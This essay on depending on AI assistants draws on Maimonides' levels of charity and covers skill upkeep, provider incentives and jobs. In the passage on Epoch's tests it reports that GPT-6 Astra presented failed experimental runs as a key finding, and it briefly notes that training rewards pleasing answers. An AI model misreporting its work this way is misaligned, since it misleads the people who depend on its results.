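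The community also benefits from having more people who can help others, and making answers easy to get does nothing to maintain their number. Most of the students interviewed for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* said that help from classmates now often came by way of AI. One described putting a classmate's question to ChatGPT and passing back the answer. That student seemed to be giving help but added nothing the classmate couldn't have got alone. If everyone in an office worked this way, nobody could help the analyst on a day when the assistant failed.

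### When the supply stops

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks. They had not caused the withdrawal and could not have avoided it by paying more.

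The withdrawal probably did less harm than it could have. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only on 9 June, which left few people time to build their work around it. The company's other models kept running, and customers could also switch to its competitors. Someone who went back to an older model and worked a little more slowly had relied on Fable 5 but did not depend on it. The episode therefore shows more about the risk of depending on one model than about the risk of depending on AI in general. A longer interruption affecting several companies would be a much harder test of whether people depend on AI.

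Further restrictions are possible. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, describes the government's new arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published its framework, and Conner lists which models it covers as an open question. A business that relies on an advanced model can't easily tell whether the framework covers that model.

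Other interruptions are more ordinary, such as the brief failures in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support. A provider can also raise its price or retire a model without a government order. A few hours without help are a nuisance for an analyst who once knew how to write formulas, but one who never learned may miss her deadline.

### Renting help and owning a tool

The analyst's assistant is a hosted service, so it runs on the provider's computers and she reaches it over the internet. She could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a suitable computer can download and run such a model. In November, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, reported using one called Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop.

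Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This is a problem for a government worried about misuse, but it protects the analyst, because the developer can't switch off the copy on her laptop, raise its price or record her questions.

A model on the analyst's own machine is like the tools that Maimonides' law lets a craftsman keep when he cannot pay his debts. A hosted model works just as well, but its owner can withdraw it.

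The open-weight model also fits the fourth level of charity better than a hosted service. The user knows who published the model, but the publisher doesn't have to know who uses it or for what, just as the sage did not see who took the coins.

Giving someone a machine to rely on might reach the first level, as some outright gifts do. If a charity gave a struggling translator a computer with a good translation model, he might earn a living with it for years. He couldn't do the same work without it, but a carpenter can't do much without a saw either, and nobody would call the carpenter dependent in Maimonides' sense.

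I think the comparison holds only if the translator already knows both languages. Building something with a saw takes a carpenter's skill, but the model can produce a whole translation for someone who can't tell whether it is right. A translator who can't check the work still has to ask somebody whether the contract he has just translated makes sense, even though he owns the tool. His customers can also download the same model, so they have a reason to pay him only if he adds something to what it produces.

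Owning a model also has practical drawbacks. One small enough for a laptop is usually weaker than the best hosted models. Laptops break, and a model that nobody updates won't include this year's tax rules. Many people would need help installing one, so they would be asking a colleague again.

### Who gains if the need continues

A donor to a charity fund gains nothing if the poor stay poor, but an AI company may lose money when a user no longer needs it, though how much depends on how it charges. If customers pay for each request, it loses sales when the analyst learns to write her own formulas. With a flat subscription, the company earns the same however often she asks, and each answer costs it money, so it would do best if she asked rarely but always renewed. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer she spends with the assistant, so it has the most reason to keep her chatting.

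Maimonides tells givers to contribute to a charity fund only if its manager is trustworthy, wise and competent (10:8). Today this rule would apply most directly to a school or an employer that chooses an AI assistant for other people. In West Health's survey, 11% of recent users said an AI had recommended something about their health that they believed was unsafe, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Many people evidently use these tools without the confidence that Maimonides thought a giver should have.

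Rabbi Chananya protected the poor with his own money. By that standard, a trustworthy AI company would sometimes accept a loss for the sake of its users.

Some evidence suggests that companies will. Anthropic supported Shen and Tamkin's research, despite its unwelcome result, and set limits on reliance in Claude's constitution. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes. But none of this may have cost them much so far. Anthropic's rule on retaining data from Fable 5 is a clearer sacrifice, since the company acknowledges "real costs for us with customers". However, the rule is meant to prevent misuse, and customers give up some privacy for it.

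Other evidence suggests the opposite. The usual training rewards assistants for help that pleases people immediately. The companies and researchers who build assistants also tend to treat heavy use as a sign of success. Stamatis and colleagues, for example, checked what people had said about Ash's helpfulness against the number of sessions they had with it. A therapist would not usually take increasingly frequent visits as proof that patients were getting better.

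In their own results, use and helpfulness ratings did not rise together. People who mentioned shame rated Ash higher but did not use it more. People who mentioned the cost of therapy had 70% more sessions, but their ratings were not clearly higher. They may have kept returning because they had nowhere else to go. A company could mistake this lack of alternatives for satisfaction, though the results don't show that Slingshot AI wants its users to stay unwell.

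Human helpers can have the same conflict of interest. A tutor who charges by the lesson earns more from a slow pupil, and parents deal with this by looking at exam results. Maimonides' business partner avoids the conflict because he profits only if the poor man does well. An employer could try to give an AI company a similar interest by testing staff without the assistant once a year and paying the company more if they had improved.

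A user who distrusts an AI provider can switch to a competitor or run a model at home, as Maimonides advised givers to avoid a badly run charity fund. Either is easier for someone who keeps their instructions, examples and finished work in their own files than for someone whose years of work exist only in the provider's chat history.

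## Which skills are worth keeping when the machine can do the task

An analyst who keeps her own files can change providers when one serves her poorly. She will still have days when no assistant is available, or when hers gives her a formula that doesn't work. She could prepare by learning to write lookup formulas herself, but learning them and practising enough to remember them both take time. Whether that is worth the time depends largely on how often those days come.

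### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows which quantities matter. It is an invented illustration, not a result from research. Learning a skill and keeping it repays the cost when

*n·q·S* + *v* > *L* + *f·n·Δ*

- *n* is the number of times she will need the task done in future.
- *q* is the chance, each time, that the AI is absent or wrong.
- *S* is the number of hours the skill saves her when that happens.
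- *v* is what the skill is worth to her for its own sake, expressed in hours.
- *L* is the number of hours it takes to learn.
- *f* is the share of the tasks she does by hand to stay in practice.
- *Δ* is the extra time, in hours, that each of those takes.

Suppose the analyst will need 200 more formulas. Learning to write them takes her ten hours, and knowing how saves her four hours each time the AI fails. She writes one formula in twenty herself to stay in practice, which takes half an hour longer than asking the AI. She gets no pleasure from writing formulas, so *v* is zero.

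She spends 10 + 0.05 × 200 × 0.5 = 15 hours on the skill, and it saves her 200 × 4 × *q*, or 800*q*, hours. The two are equal when *q* is 15/800, or 1.875%, about one failure in every 53 formulas. If the AI fails 2% of the time, she saves 16 hours, a net gain of one hour. If it fails 0.5% of the time, she saves only 4 hours, a net loss of 11.

Few people know their assistant's failure rate well enough to tell 2% from 0.5%. The rate is also likely to fall as models improve, and the average over all 200 formulas matters to her, not this month's rate.

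Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| What changes | Hours to recover | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1.875% |
| She will need only 20 more formulas | 10.5 | 13.125% |
| She can already write them | 5 | 0.625% |
| She values the skill for itself at 12 hours | 3 | 0.375% |
| It makes three later skills three hours quicker to learn | 6 | 0.75% |
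| It saves her 40 hours at each failure, not four | 15 | 0.1875% |

The manager who has written formulas for ten years already has the skill, so it only has to be useful enough to justify the time she spends practicing. If the AI fails 1% of the time, she should keep practicing and the analyst should not bother to learn. Both decisions are sensible, but if every office made them, nobody would be able to write a formula once the managers had retired.

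A skill that people need for learning other skills has value beyond its direct uses. Liu and colleagues made this argument about fractions and algebra. The extra value exists only if the person goes on to learn the later skills, so it matters more at fourteen than at sixty.

If *v* is 15 hours or more, the analyst should learn the skill even if the AI never fails. She could estimate *v* by asking how long she would spend on the skill if it had no practical use. For lookup formulas, the answer is probably zero. But people spend thousands of hours on chess even though computers have played it better than any human for decades, and for those players the rest of the calculation hardly matters.

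The calculation also uses only averages. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the analyst can expect one failure in 200 formulas, but there is a 37% chance that none will fail. A failure could also come an hour before a board meeting. She could reasonably spend 15 hours guarding against that, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

### When the employer decides

The analyst in this calculation does the work of keeping the skill and gets all the benefit. But at work, her employer has a large say in how much she does by hand. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models the employer's decision mathematically over two periods.

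In their model, a worker's skill, *s*, is the share of a standard workload she would complete correctly on her own. The AI's capability, *α*, is the share it completes when it is working, and *π* is the chance that it fails. The employer chooses *h*, from 0 to 1, which is how much of the work goes through the worker. When the AI is working, output is

*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)

where *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly her involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, output is simply *s*. Singh and colleagues concentrate on workers who are less good than the AI. Take an AI that completes 90% of the work, a worker who would complete 50%, and a *δ* of 0.5. Involving her fully cuts output from 90% to 70%, so the employer would do it only for the sake of her future skill.

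Her skill fades if the employer leaves everything to the AI, and it grows if she is involved enough. The level of involvement that just preserves it is

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

where *γ* is how fast skill fades and *φ* is how fast she learns. Singh and colleagues use 0.3 and 0.5 for these in one of their examples. With those values, 57% of the work has to go through her if the AI fails 45% of the time, but 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. A reliable AI gives her less practice through its failures, so the employer has to arrange more.

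These rates are illustrative, and *h* includes checking the AI's work as well as doing it by hand. Still, the formula shows a weakness in the simpler calculation, which assumes that writing one formula in twenty is always enough to stay in practice. If the analyst had to write 90% of them, the time she spends would rise from 15 hours to 100, and learning would be worthwhile only if the AI failed more than 12.5% of the time.

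An employer whose workers can't leave maintains their skills only as a backup for the AI. It trains them only to the level needed to cover for the AI. It involves the least skilled workers most in the task, because they improve fastest and their wages are lowest. If the AI becomes more reliable, the employer involves workers less. Improving the AI's performance while it is working doesn't change the employer's decision, because the workers' skill matters only when the AI is down.

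The result can reverse when workers can move between two employers who pay the same wage for the same skill. The employers then compete by offering jobs that teach more. Under some conditions, they most involve skilled workers who are nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages most. Beginners may get the least practice, even though they have more to learn than anyone else.

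The worker's interests differ from the employer's because she takes her skill with her. In the model, any improvement raises her later wages, wherever she works. An employer whose workers can't leave wants them to have only enough skill to cover the AI's failures. In the final period it stops involving her altogether because it has no more failures to prepare for, even though she still has a career ahead of her.

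Competition for workers doesn't reliably close this gap. If workers give little weight to what a job will teach them, two competing employers each invest no more in skill than a single employer would, and usually less, because a rival may hire the people they train. In one of Singh and colleagues' numerical examples, one employer involves its workers fully and the other doesn't involve them at all. The second earns 3.6% more per worker because it can hire people the first has trained.

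This is theoretical work with no new measurements. It also assumes that workers at or above the AI's level never lose skill, however little they use it, so it can't describe the experienced manager who has stopped writing formulas. But the conflict it describes doesn't depend on that assumption. An analyst who lets her employer decide how much she practices may get enough practice for the company's needs but too little for her own. Some employers do insist on practice. Singh and colleagues mention that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

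### Noticing that the AI is wrong

Both models assume that people know when the AI has failed. People notice an outage, but they can miss a formula that returns a plausible wrong total, and someone who doesn't notice the error won't use her skill to correct it.

Suppose one formula in a hundred contains a hidden error that would waste 20 hours of the analyst's colleagues' time, and her skill lets her catch half of these errors. Over 200 formulas, she saves them 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 hours. Checking each formula for three minutes takes her 10 hours. The remaining 10 hours cover two thirds of the time the skill takes her, before counting any failure she would have noticed anyway. Most of that benefit goes to her colleagues, though, and she might leave it out of her own calculation.

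The research group Epoch AI has looked for such errors by trying to hand its own work to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were much easier to see than others. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a graphic that anyone could see it was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who had never run such an experiment might well have believed it.

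*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models Epoch had tried on its real work met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

AI can already do some simpler work well enough. Epoch dropped basic charts from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates making them. Its staff have little reason to practise drawing them as a precaution.

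Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of the newest models are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder to spot. If so, a person who checks AI output will find fewer mistakes each year but need more skill to find them.

Omissions can be especially hard to notice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes Anna, a homeowner who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer. Nothing in the answer was false, so Anna could have noticed the gap only if she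 already knew the rule. Surge AI sells training and testing services to AI developers and has a commercial reason to publicise such gaps, but readers can easily follow the example without trusting the company's scores.

Checking a task doesn't always take the same skill as doing it. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe an accountant at a restaurant chain whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a program she had never used. She had ChatGPT write the code, which she still couldn't write herself, and compared the results with her own Excel reports and the company's accounts. Sometimes the AI gave her figures for the whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days, and she caught this because she had worked in restaurant accounting for fifteen years.

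Maya is one anonymised client of one of the authors, so her case shows only that such checking is possible. It still suggests that the retail analyst could do without the dollar signs if she knew roughly what a month's sales should come to. But Maya had reliable figures to compare with, whereas nobody had a second set of results for GPT-6 Astra's experiment. Finding the flaw in that experiment took someone who knew how to run one.

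The skills needed for checking may also be the ones that fade first. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to track the situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. An office that wants to preserve skill should therefore spend its practice time finding faults in reports rather than typing formulas from memory.

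Maya had learned accounting before she used AI. Rousse and Scapini worry about how others will develop judgement like hers if AI takes over the junior work in which people form it. They propose, but haven't tested, an apprenticeship in which a novice accountant does some of the reconciliations by hand, compares AI output with examples known to be right, and hears from an experienced colleague why a particular answer is or isn't good enough.

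The usual data also would not show whether people are still acquiring this judgement. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of millions of conversations with AI mostly show skilled people using abilities they already have. An accounting firm could look highly productive in such records for years while none of its trainees learned to read a balance sheet.

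### When clients stop paying for the skill

The break-even calculation includes the hours a skill saves when the AI fails, but it leaves out wages. For anyone who lives by a skill, wages can outweigh everything the calculation includes. A freelance illustrator, for example, has benefited from learning to draw mainly by being paid for drawings.

AI has begun to produce work that clients would accept. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

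This is compatible with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard. A freelance brief usually has to include everything an outsider needs to know to do the job, while much of what an employer wants is never written down. Freelancers may therefore be unable to sell a skill while it is still valuable inside a company.

Even if AI can do 41.3% of the projects, most still need a person. But the freelancers who used to do the automated projects may now compete for the rest, which would push down prices even for people whose work is as good as ever. Some freelancers could earn a living checking AI output, provided that clients can't easily judge it themselves. Margondai and colleagues find evidence from experiments of this shift towards specifying and verifying work, but so far almost none in labour-market data.

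*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, employers never hired these missing workers, rather than laying them off.

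They caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates also discourage hiring, and many companies overhired during the pandemic. The timing supports this caution, since April 2023 was only about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around AI. The estimate of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that office work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

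The report's figures on junior jobs point more directly to AI, but the change is small. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, and it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

Employers' own reports give a different impression. According to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), the Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers that spring. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it. The survey counts employers rather than jobs, so a few large companies could have cut more jobs than many small ones added. AI may also have had little effect on junior hiring so far.

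A person who is never hired can't use the skill at work, so *n* in the calculation may fall to zero. She also has to pay for all the learning herself, without knowing whether it will get her a job. The young analyst with a broken formula at least has a job in which to practise.

### Finding someone work that AI can do

Maimonides counted finding someone work as a form of first-level aid. In his time, only people could copy a letter or build a wall. Jacobs has already pointed out that a job may pay too little to end someone's need to ask for help. Now the AI assistant helping someone apply for a job may also be able to do that job.

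According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, entry-level jobs get work done and also provide training. Beginners' routine work has helped pay for that training. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, an employer who still hires beginners is paying mainly to teach them. This is closer to charity than an ordinary job was, and fewer employers will offer it unless they expect the beginners to stay.

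The simplest response is to find the man work in a different occupation, and there may be plenty. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also estimates that roughly 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Many of the growing jobs are in healthcare, construction and management, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These projections depend heavily on how fast companies adopt AI.

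If they are roughly right, a helper can't just introduce an office clerk to a hospital manager. She may also have to pay for the clerk's course and support his family until he qualifies. In Maimonides' terms, she would be giving the clerk a gift or a loan as well as a job. The main part of the aid would be training, which Maimonides' list leaves out.

An employer can also create different work for the people AI replaces. Rousse and Scapini give the example of IKEA, which introduced an AI assistant for routine customer questions and retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers to advise customers on interior design. The workers kept an income and gained a skill they could use in other jobs. It is unclear how long that skill will be safe, since AI can also suggest kitchen layouts.

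Some useful jobs have no employer with the money to pay for them. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he puts full employment ahead of cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them, which would also help with the low wages that Jacobs describes.

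Maimonides might have approved of creating such jobs. He advised householders to hire the poor instead of keeping slaves. Slaves could have done the work, but he wanted the householder to give it to someone who needed the wage. By the same reasoning, a shop owner who could leave her bookkeeping to an AI might pay a neighbour to do it.

She would have to consider what work the neighbour would do. If he checks the AI's figures and sometimes finds a mistake, he is earning his wage. If he copies out totals that nobody needs, he is receiving an allowance for keeping office hours, and he will probably realise it. The sages whom Maimonides admired did work that people needed, such as chopping firewood. Sperling's proposal does better on this point than the shop owner's, because an old man who needs help getting dressed still needs it when an AI can do the accounts.
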